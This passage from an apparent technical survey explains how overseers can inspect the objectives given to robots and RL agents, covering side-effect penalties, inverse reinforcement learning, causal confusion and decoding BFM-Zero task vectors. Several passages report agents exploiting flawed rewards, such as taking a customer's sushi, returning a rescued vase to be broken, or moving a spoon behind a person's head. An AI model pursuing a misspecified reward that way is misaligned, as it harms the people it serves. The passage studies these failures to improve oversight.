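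Another remedy is to change which features the encoder emphasizes. Hu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel so that distances between encodings followed differences in a chosen list of variables, such as the block's position and angle. Average success rose on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of their planners. An overseer can also read the list to see which differences should count. But *SWIM* (2026) points out that irrelevant or redundant variables on the list can still influence the encoder.

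Toso and colleagues instead trained an encoder to treat two scenes as similar if they would develop in similar ways. In the maze, this almost eliminated the effect of the background. But the method could also discard details the user cares about. A red apple and a green one roll the same way, so an encoder that ignored everything irrelevant to movement would treat pictures of them as the same goal, even if the user wanted the red one.

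### Adding what the goal omits

The most readable way to fill a gap in a symbolic goal is to list what must not happen while the agent pursues it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) study planners that accept a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, such as "the vase is broken". An overseer can read such a condition as easily as the goal itself. But someone has to think of each condition in advance, and as Mechergui and Sreedharan noted, designers don't forbid things that seem impossible to them.

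A general penalty for side effects avoids the need to list which ones are unwanted. Klassen and colleagues' planners look for plans that interfere as little as possible with what other agents could otherwise have done. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to how far the world has moved from a *baseline* state. The agent should walk round a vase to avoid the penalty, but still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

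The choice of baseline affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any lasting change, including changes that other people make. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, as it would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removed both incentives in their experiments.

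The penalty also needs a measure of how much has changed. Krakovna and colleagues use the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so the penalty grows with each vase broken, but by quickly shrinking amounts. In a room where the only lasting changes are broken vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty, if we ignore how long states take to reach. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. An agent that had already broken nine vases would have almost no reason to avoid breaking the tenth, which few overseers would guess from the phrase "penalty for side effects".

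Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she took care not to break it. Their algorithm calculates how Alice would have acted under each reward function she might have had, and favours those that make the current state of the room likely. It then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified.

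In small simulated rooms, this worked in some cases where penalties failed. An agent that avoided all change broke a moving toy train to keep it in place. Shah and colleagues' agent inferred that Alice cared whether the train was intact but not where it was. In another room, the train needed batteries, and one of the two was gone. The agent inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it supplied the remaining battery. A penalty for side effects would have discouraged this.

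The inferred reward is a list of weights on named features, so an overseer could read it and remove mistakes. For example, the agent wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing one almost as well as the correct explanation, and that she slightly liked standing on carpets, because the paths to the door usually crossed them. But the features have names only because Shah and colleagues wrote them by hand. They also gave the algorithm a complete model of how each room works.

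The method can't detect a preference that never affected what Alice did. In the last room, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's route to its goal. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that Alice had been careful, and the robot walked through it.

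## How much of an objective can be read from demonstrations?

Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred what Alice wanted from the state of her room. If Alice instead records herself crossing the room, the robot has more evidence, because the recording shows her stepping round the vase. Anyone who watches the recording can also check whether she did the task properly.

But the agent still has to work out what to do in situations that Alice never recorded. In *behavioural cloning*, a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, and the agent takes the predicted actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and the agent maximises it. A forward-backward agent averages the recorded states into a task vector. An overseer who approves the recording has still not checked the network, reward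 function or vector that the agent gets from it.

### Rewards that fit the same recordings

Suppose a driver records a week of driving in a town where every school has a speed camera outside and there are no other cameras. The driver always slows to 30 near the schools. Either of these rewards would explain that:

```python
def reward_a(car):
    return car.progress - 10 * (car.speed > 30 and car.near_school)

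def reward_b(car):
    return car.progress - 10 * (car.speed > 30 and car.near_camera)
```

The two functions give the same value at every moment of every recording, so another year of driving in this town wouldn't help an overseer choose between them. In a town where one school has no camera, a car trained on the second reward would pass that school at full speed. The overseer could spot the difference at once by reading the code, but couldn't find it in the recordings.

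Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given behaviour if the demonstrator acts optimally. A reward fits if, in every state, no other action leads to more valuable states on average than the demonstrated action does. A state's value is the return that the demonstrator would collect from there onwards. A reward of 0 everywhere always fits, so Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it can't distinguish between the two driving rewards, which give identical margins in the town with the cameras.

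Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much ambiguity would remain after unlimited demonstrations. A perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. Someone who makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often, reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad it is. Even then, two things remain ambiguous in the situations the demonstrator can reach: whether the reward includes shaping bonuses that are later deducted, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes when an action's result depends on chance.

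For example, suppose a robot drops a ball on a ridge, and the ball is equally likely to roll left or right. One reward gives 0 for either outcome, while another gives 10 for left and −10 for right. Dropping the ball is worth 0 on average under both, so no one could tell from the robot's behaviour on this ridge which reward it has. If the ridge slopes so that the ball always rolls right, dropping it is worth 0 under the first reward and −10 under the second.

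Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. But they prove that if an action has different consequences in a new environment, the demonstrations may place no limit on the inferred reward for that action there. The proof applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as in the ball example. Consequences normally change when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the driving example, a single trip past a school without a camera might be enough.

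An agent can sometimes behave well without identifying the demonstrator's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, an agent that matches the demonstrator's long-run total for every feature earns the same return, whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's own reward, but it may never recover that reward. This is enough for someone who only wants a competent imitation, but an overseer who reads the inferred weights could learn something false about what the demonstrator wanted.

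### What people want and how they plan

Real demonstrators also procrastinate, forget things and give in to temptation. To learn what they want, an algorithm has to separate their reward from their *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward can explain any behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. If Alice eats cake every afternoon, for instance, all of these explanations fit:

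| What Alice wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To eat cake | She picks the best action |
| To avoid cake | She picks the worst action |
| Nothing | She eats cake whatever her reward is |
| To eat less cake | She plans sensibly but gives in at four o'clock |

Watching Alice in more places may not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Preferring the simplest explanation may not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs, and the third is among the simplest possible. The fourth may well be true, but it is probably more complicated, because it has to specify when Alice gives in and how easily. This last claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument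 assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind.

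This makes demonstrations seem easier to audit than they are. An overseer who watches Alice's recording will apply human assumptions without noticing, while the algorithm applies the assumptions its designers programmed. The overseer may therefore be right about what Alice wants but wrong about what the robot has inferred.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Designers often assume that demonstrators are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions with higher probability. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case, a slight error in this assumption can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the squared error in the inferred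 reward is more than half the largest possible. But this demonstrator deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

They also prove that, under a stricter condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most (2/c) × D. Roughly, the condition is that an action that becomes less likely as some part of the reward increases never becomes more likely again as that part increases further. D measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, so for a given c, halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

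To test this on people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten of them playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved from assuming a near-perfect pilot to modelling how people really played. However, they had built that model from the same ten people's recordings, and the reward had only one unknown number.

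Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measure error by the distance between rewards. By that measure, a reward of 0.001 for eating cake is almost the same as one of −0.001, although they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two rewards rank all possible policies. They find that, under the standard models, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be even roughly correct if the algorithm uses a slightly wrong discount factor for the demonstrator, a slightly wrong model of the environment or slightly inaccurate observations of behaviour.

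The discount factor shows how this can happen. A reward might give 9,700 points for entering the kitchen, then subtract 300 for each further step inside and 10,000 for stepping out. At a discount factor of 0.97, the gains and penalties cancel exactly, so the reward has no effect on behaviour. An algorithm that assumes 0.97 could therefore attribute this reward to someone who doesn't care about the kitchen. But at 0.98 the later penalties count for more, and an agent maximising the reward would stay out of the kitchen.

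Nobody would think this reward plausible, and an algorithm that considered only simpler rewards could not infer it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards this way may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is among those allowed. Their disagreement with Hong and colleagues is therefore partly about how much designers know beforehand. Estimating the position of a landing pad is much safer than choosing among all possible rewards. Some mistakes are also harmless. If a demonstrator is noisily rational, an algorithm can be completely wrong about how noisy they are and still rank every policy correctly.

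### Options the demonstrator never considered

Demonstrators also choose only from the options they notice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

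Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a demonstrator was choosing among. In small simulated worlds where a route to a goal could cross lava, the robot inferred from one demonstrated route how much the demonstrator minded lava and extra steps. The mistake typically didn't change how well the robot then behaved. The results were worst when the robot considered a better route that the demonstrator didn't know, and the demonstrator had considered routes that the robot didn't know. The average loss was then 2.06 points, and the largest was 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal earned 2.

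In the extreme case, the demonstrator picked the less bad of two poor routes, but the robot compared that route only with better ones. It therefore inferred that the demonstrator preferred long routes through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of possible routes, which is more likely to include the bad ones the demonstrator rejected. An overseer can't check that list against the recording, which shows only the route the demonstrator took.

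### What an average leaves out

A forward-backward agent doesn't need a model of the demonstrator, but its averaging can discard most of what the overseer sees. In the four-room building, a guard who splits their time equally between the hall and the study produces the vector (0, 0), because the two rooms' vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), cancel. A guard who alternates between the kitchen and the lab also produces (0, 0). The two guards never enter the same room, yet the agent can't tell their demonstrations apart, or distinguish either from a reward of 0 everywhere.

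A slight imbalance in the times makes the result more definite but no better. If the first guard spends 51 seconds in the hall and 49 in the study, rescaling the average gives the vector for the hall as a goal, so the agent goes to the hall and stays there. With the times swapped, it would stay in the study. An overseer who watched both recordings would probably describe them as the same patrol.

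A longer vector would solve part of the problem. With four numbers, z could record the share of time the guard spent in each room. But it would still be the same for a guard who changed rooms every minute and one who changed once at lunchtime, if both spent the same share of time in each room. To record the order of the visits, the agent would need the moving window that motion-tracking robots use.

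### Accidental patterns in the examples

Behavioural cloning can also fail through *causal confusion*, in which the network predicts the demonstrator's actions from something that merely accompanies them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car that learns from video of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off. The same network would drive well if it were trained with the dashboard hidden.

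They also discuss an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. Two networks with the same design learned from overhead images, but one also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that was also given the recent path predicted the demonstrator better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, because the recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, which usually predicts what they will do next. An overseer who used the standard check, testing predictions on held-out recordings, would have chosen the worse driver.

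Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced the same kind of mistake in a real robot arm. They further trained π0, a large model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, on recordings that showed one object from one camera position and a second object from another. When the researchers asked for one object with the camera placed where it had been for the other, the arm often ignored the instruction and carried out the task that belonged to that position. It succeeded in only 20% of these tests. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%, and the arm no longer chose its task by camera position.

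There was nothing wrong with any single recording here. To find the fault, an overseer would have had to compare recordings and notice that each object always appeared with the same viewpoint. Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strong such a link is when two sets of recordings have no objects or viewpoints in common:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety, in bits, of objects and viewpoints within the two sets. With one object and one viewpoint in each set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the object. With four objects and four viewpoints in each set, all equally common, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

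The formula assumes that objects and viewpoints vary independently within each set. In a simulation where each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success on new combinations to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that more data helps only if it "introduces the relevant variation".

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Cupid, a method that can help an overseer find which demonstrations caused a robot's failures. In one task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly happened in front of a white background. In tests with that background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, making the top book fall, and only 44% of attempts succeeded. Cupid identified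 the demonstrations that caused the failures, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

An inferred reward can also pick up accidental patterns. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained rewards on comparisons between pairs of simulated runs instead of demonstrations. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The learned reward ranked pairs of unseen runs correctly 97.6% of the time, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

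In nearly all the runs, the spoon approached from the front, and the learned reward increased as the spoon moved towards the face. The reward kept increasing after the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot got the most reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. If the reward were written in readable code, the error would be a missing absolute value, which a careful reviewer might catch. A reviewer watching the runs would have almost no evidence of the error, because the spoon hardly ever went past the mouth.

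Causal confusion remains common. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot models packing a fast-food order skipped the burger and went to the fries, because they tracked progress using superficial cues such as which items remained. Guo, Dong and colleagues call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026).

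### What demonstrations add

Demonstrations nevertheless contain requirements that people rarely write down. Abbeel and Ng point out that it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should balance the things that matter on the road. A good driver balances them on every trip without putting numbers on them. The Meta humanoid's natural gait likewise came from its recordings.

Guo and colleagues describe a task whose reward would be especially hard to write. A robot had to insert a plug into a socket, which takes precision at the moment of contact. A human operator took over whenever the robot was about to miss, and a small network learned from these interventions to correct the robot's movements. Two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10% to 53.3%, without anyone designing a reward. The method also did better than HIL-SERL, which uses human interventions for reinforcement learning.

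They had to withhold the robot's planned movement from the small network to avoid a form of causal confusion. With that input, the network could have learned to cancel the planned movement and imitate the operator from scratch, which was too hard to learn from so few examples. Without it, the network learned a correction instead.

People also don't need to know how to program to give or judge a demonstration. Someone who has never seen a reward function can show a robot how to lay a table, and can spot a misplaced fork in someone else's recording. But demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, and the Lunar Lander players crashed even though they were trying to land. Judging is often easier because, as Tien and colleagues note, people can compare two runs without the expertise to perform the task, so a player who keeps crashing may still recognise a good landing.

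## Can a task vector be translated back into something readable?

An overseer can't read a forward-backward agent's task vector directly, but a short formula turns it back into a score for every state. These scores make up the *implied reward*, the reward function that the agent's policy should be maximising.

### The formula

The implied reward of a vector z in a state s is

r_z(s) = B(s)·(C⁻¹z)

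C, often written E[BBᵀ], is a matrix of the average product of every pair of entries of B over the training states. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, corrects for entries of B that overlap or differ in size. Developers usually train B so that C stays close to the identity matrix, in which case the correction changes little and the score is roughly B(s)·z.

The formula follows from the factorisation that training aims for:

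M(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Multiply both sides by B(s′) and add up over all states s′. The left side becomes the discounted total of B's outputs along the path of the policy for z, and the right side becomes C times F(s, a, z). Now multiply both sides by C⁻¹ and take the dot product with z:

discounted total of r_z along the path = F(s, a, z)·z

The policy for z takes the action that maximises F·z, which is the action that leads to the most implied reward. Touati and colleagues give this derivation, and *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) writes out the summation. Touati and colleagues also use the implied reward in training, by adding a term that adjusts F until F·z matches the return under r_z. Li and colleagues train BFM-Zero with the same kind of term, so its policies learn partly from the implied reward.

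The formula needs only z and B, so it works on a vector from any source. For a goal state, z is B(goal), and the score is roughly B(s)·B(goal), which measures how similar s is to the goal under B. An overseer could use this score to see which other states the agent treats as nearly as good as the goal, such as a T-pose with drooping arms. The calculation also takes little compute, because B has only about 0.2 million of BFM-Zero's 440 million parameters.

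### Decoding the four-room building

In the building with four equally common rooms, C is the identity, so each room's implied reward is the dot product of its B with z. The table shows six objectives decoded this way, two of them from earlier examples.

| Objective | z | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: 1 in the kitchen | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Code: 0.5 in the kitchen, −0.5 in the lab | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
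| Code: −1 in the lab | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Code: 2 in the kitchen, 1 in the lab | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recording: a guard, 51% in the hall and 49% in the study | (0.02, −0.02) | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Code: −1 in the kitchen and the lab, uneven sample | (−0.02, −0.02) | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When code that gives a reward of 1 in the kitchen is turned into a task vector and translated back, the implied reward also includes a penalty for the lab that was not in the code. Suppose two equally long routes lead from the study to the kitchen, one through the hall and one through the lab. Under the original code, both routes are equally good, but an agent that maximises the implied reward will go through the hall.

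You can't tell from the vector which of the first four programs someone wrote. "Go to the kitchen" and "stay out of the lab" produce the same two numbers, and so does a program that rewards the agent for being in the lab. An overseer who has only the vector can therefore learn what the agent is likely to pursue, but not what its designer asked for.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains why the implied reward is still sometimes the right one to act on. Many different rewards share the same short vector, and Ollivier proves that the best policy for a vector is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. If every state's reward is an independent random number, that average is the implied reward. The −0.5 in the lab is therefore a kind of best guess about a room that the vector describes incompletely.

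The rewards in real requests are not random numbers, and Ollivier notes that the result generally fails for other kinds of reward, such as reaching a single goal. Someone who knew that the code gave a positive reward in exactly one room could work out from z that the room was the kitchen, and would have no reason to think the lab was bad.

An overseer who still has the code can do better by subtracting the implied reward from the coded reward in each state. The difference is the part of the objective that the vector has lost. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* describes a 2025 method, ReLA, that trains an extra network on this difference to improve z, but an overseer could also inspect it directly. If the difference is the same in every state, it is harmless as long as the agent can't end the episode early. If it varies, the overseer can see which states to worry about.

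This comparison would catch the faults in the last two rows of the table. The guard's patrol gave the hall and the study almost equal time, but the decoded vector rewards one and penalises the other. In the last row, the code penalises the lab while the decoded vector rewards it. Rescaling z to its usual length turns a score as small as 0.04 into 2.

### A procedure for reading a vector

For a humanoid, there are far too many states to put in a table, so an overseer would have to work from a sample of recorded ones. The calculation takes three lines:

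```python
C = mean([outer(B(s), B(s)) for s in states])
weights = solve(C, z)
scores = [dot(B(s), weights) for s in states]
```

The overseer can then sort the states by score and look at pictures of the highest and lowest. For "walking with left hand up", the highest-scoring states should show a moving figure with its left hand raised. If most of them also have the right hand up, the vector probably doesn't distinguish the two requests well. The lowest-scoring states matter just as much, because they show unstated aversions like the one to the lab.

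Pictures don't show which of their details produced the score, so a further step is to use ordinary regression to fit the scores with named features, such as forward speed and wrist height. This gives each feature a weight, and the result looks like a line of reward code. The regression also gives the share of the variation in the scores that the features don't explain, which the overseer needs to see.

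The four rooms show why. If the only named feature is "in the kitchen", it explains two thirds of the variation in the first decoded reward. The remaining third comes from the difference between the lab and the other two rooms. An overseer who saw only the fitted line would conclude that the agent likes the kitchen and would miss its aversion to the lab. On a humanoid, a large unexplained share could also mean that the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. The original code for this task gives reward only if the robot is walking *and* has its hand up, which no weighted sum of speed and height can reproduce.

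Only parts of this procedure have published precedents. Computing the implied reward is a routine part of training, and Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees, a simpler kind of model, to reward functions in 2019 to find the important features. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) object in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a simplified model may miss the faults of the original, which is a good reason to report how much of the reward the simpler model leaves unexplained. Sorting recorded states by implied reward and fitting named features to it merely follow from the formula. There seems to be no published test of whether either step helps people predict what a robot will do.

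F and B can also be used to predict where the agent will go. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* shows how to estimate how much more often a policy will visit a state than the training data did. The estimate is (1 − γ) times the dot product of B(s) with the average of F over the starting states. The paper uses these estimates to find better vectors, but an overseer could use them to list the states that the robot will probably visit most. Such a list might show that the robot will pass through the lab on its way to the kitchen, which can't be seen from the implied reward alone. The estimates are only approximate. For example, the formula can give negative values, which are impossible for a visit ratio, so the paper has to force them to be positive.

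### Earlier tools for inspecting learned rewards

A humanoid's implied reward comes from a neural network, so an overseer might also try tools that researchers have used on other learned rewards. Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They argued that a reward is often easier to understand than the policy trained on it, much as a passenger can know that a taxi is going to the airport without being able to predict its turns.

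In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a grid. The true reward was 1 when it reached the block and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each step, then made *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The network's output depended little on the earlier picture, even though that picture was needed to tell where the goal had been.

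They suspected that the network was only detecting whether a goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with pictures that would never occur in the game. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the goal was removed entirely, and about 0 when there were two goals and the agent was standing on one. An agent with this reward would therefore be rewarded for using any object that deleted the goals. Even so, in a world with two ordinary goals, agents trained on the network's reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

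In the video game Seaquest, another network's predictions depended most on the score display. Removing the display made the network's rewards much noisier, but an agent trained on them still did reasonably well, scoring 540 compared with 712 for one trained with the display. These tools therefore show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will matter to the agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the two best states changes the outputs only slightly but may change the behaviour completely, while multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect the behaviour at all.

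Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to. The same applies to a decoded task vector. If its highest-scoring states look right, the overseer knows that those states score highly but has learned little about states that nobody thought to include.

Invented states are a partial remedy. An overseer could take a recorded pose, raise the right hand, and see how the implied reward changes, much as Michaud and colleagues drew impossible grids. With BFM-Zero, the overseer would need to supply every number that B takes as input, including velocities, and B's output may be meaningless for poses unlike any in its training data.

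### What the implied reward leaves out

The implied reward leaves out the human-likeness score and the safety penalties that also shape BFM-Zero's behaviour. An overseer can read the six safety penalties fairly easily. They penalise joints near their limits, rolling ankles, slipping feet, contact between parts of the body, badly oriented feet and abrupt actions.

The human-likeness score is harder to read because it comes from a neural network that compares the robot's states with recorded human motion. The score also depends on z. Li and colleagues train the network to distinguish two kinds of pair: a recorded state with the vector of the motion it came from, and a state the policy reached with the vector the policy was given. The score should therefore favour different styles of movement for different vectors, so no single description of "moving like a person" would cover them all.

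These extra terms help explain behaviour that an overseer wouldn't guess from the decoded vector. When someone shoved the real robot hard while its goal was a T-pose, it pulled in its arms, ran several quick steps, slowed down and then spread its arms again, although the vector stayed the same throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of recovery mostly to the training method and the human-likeness and safety terms.

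Rescaling z creates another difference from the code. If an engineer multiplied a reward by ten to make the task outweigh the safety penalties, the rescaled vector would be the same as before, so the balance between task and penalties wouldn't change.

The derivation also assumes that F is accurate. Ollivier points out that a forward-backward agent's policies match the implied reward only if F is trained perfectly, and suggests training policies directly on the implied reward. According to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, recent studies have found that the vector z calculated from a reward can be systematically worse than others the agent could use. Several works, including *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), adjust z afterwards without changing the policies.

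Such adjustments complicate an audit. The usual calculation picks the vector whose implied reward best fits the code, so any adjustment worsens the fit, even if it helps the robot do the task better. In that case, an overseer who chose the vector with the closest fit would choose the worse-performing robot.

Finally, the implied reward can depend only on the information B receives. BFM-Zero's state describes only the robot's body, so no decoding could show whether the robot's objective penalises knocking someone over. *P-BFM* (2026) gives a humanoid some perception of the ground but deliberately keeps the terrain out of z. The vector specifies the intended behaviour, and the policy adapts it to uneven ground. The same decoding formula applies, but the result would not show where the robot will put its feet on a staircase.

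### One reward, several vectors

An overseer who decodes and approves a vector has not necessarily approved the reward code it came from, because the same code can produce different vectors. BFM-Zero calculates the task vector, z, from a random sample of stored states, and Li and colleagues found that repeating the calculation changed both the vector and the behaviour. Performance was fairly consistent with a reward for walking at 0.3 metres per second, but a few of the policies from a reward for standing still did very badly. Li and colleagues again suspect that the cause is the varied physics in training, which may make small samples less reliable. With the arm-raising reward, they present the same kind of variation as an advantage.

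The data used to infer a task vector also affects how good the resulting policy is. In another experiment, Li and colleagues inferred each task's vector ten times from human motion recordings and ten times from the agent's own experience. The recordings gave better policies for ordinary movements such as walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while the agent's experience gave better policies for crouching, turning on the spot and walking with a lowered body, which are rare in the recordings.

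In the four-room example, the data can change the objective even when the code stays the same. Suppose the code gives a reward of 1 in the kitchen and the hall and −1 in the study and the lab. If the sampled states are split equally among the rooms, z is (1, 0), which decodes to exactly this reward. But if 40% of the states come from the kitchen and 20% from each other room, z becomes (1, 0.2). For the same trained agent, this decodes to 1.2 in the kitchen and 0.8 in the hall, so the agent now has a reason to leave the hall for the kitchen.

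Ollivier notes that correcting for the sample's own version of C avoids this problem for any reward the vector can represent exactly. In the example, the correction restores (1, 0). For other rewards, the result can still depend on the sample.

An overseer could check for an unstable objective before the robot moves by inferring the vector ten times, decoding each result and looking for states whose scores vary widely. But nobody appears to have decoded the vectors behind BFM-Zero's poor runs, so it is unclear whether the decoded rewards would have looked wrong or whether the policies were at fault. Either way, it makes sense to save the vector that passed inspection, because running the same code again may produce a different one.

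### How interpretable is BFM-Zero's vector space?

Li and colleagues describe BFM-Zero's vectors as an "interpretable and structured" representation of behaviour. Their main evidence is plots and an experiment with intermediate vectors. The plots use t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Motions of the same style cluster together in the plots.

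The t-SNE plots are evidence that similar motions have similar vectors, but people who already knew what the motions were labeled the clusters. t-SNE can also exaggerate the gaps between clusters, and the distances between them often mean very little. The plots don't show which part of a vector makes the robot lift its left hand instead of its right.

In the other experiment, Li and colleagues calculated the vector halfway between two others and ran it on simulated and real robots. They report that this produced meaningful intermediate skills without extra training. This smoothness is useful because a space in which small changes to z caused wild changes in behaviour would be much harder to audit. However, they demonstrated it on selected examples and didn't ask anyone to predict the halfway behaviour beforehand.

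In the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues sorted clips into classes of motion. They also ran 1,000 random vectors and measured how far each resulting behaviour was from the closest recorded motion. Most distances were between 1.0 and 2.2, with a peak at 1.5. When the robot was tracking a recorded motion, the average distance was about 0.6.

Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the robot can do more than copy its recordings. But it also makes a map of labelled motions less useful to an overseer. A random vector usually produces behaviour quite unlike any labelled motion, so the obvious method of finding the one nearest to an unfamiliar vector can mislead. Vectors from real requests may be closer to familiar ones, though a vector that needs an audit is more likely to be unusual.

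### Encoders that have no such formula

The neural reward encoder of Frans and colleagues is not linear, so there is no matrix to invert. Its decoder network can predict a reward for any state from z, and an overseer could sort and inspect these predictions in the same way. But the policy learned from the original training rewards rather than from the decoder, so the decoder's predictions for a vector could be wrong without affecting what the agent does.

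It is also harder to find out which objectives a neural encoder maps to the same vector. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that compressing all rewards into a short vector gives some different rewards the same vector, and that one policy can't suit all of them. With a linear encoder, an overseer can calculate the full set of rewards that share a vector. In the four-room example, adding any amount to the rewards for the kitchen and the lab and subtracting the same amount from those for the other two rooms leaves z unchanged. With a neural encoder, the overseer would have to search for these rewards by trial and error.

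Some methods lie between these extremes. Hilbert representations, which Di Ventura and colleagues also describe, place states in a space where distance corresponds to travel time. Each vector is a direction in that space, and the agent earns reward for moving that way, so a formula again gives the reward for any step. Ollivier discusses an encoder that first computes a rough vector, then uses it to choose features for a more precise one. Two such stages can in theory represent any reward, but the matrix C then depends on the first vector.

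### Showing the objective as a video

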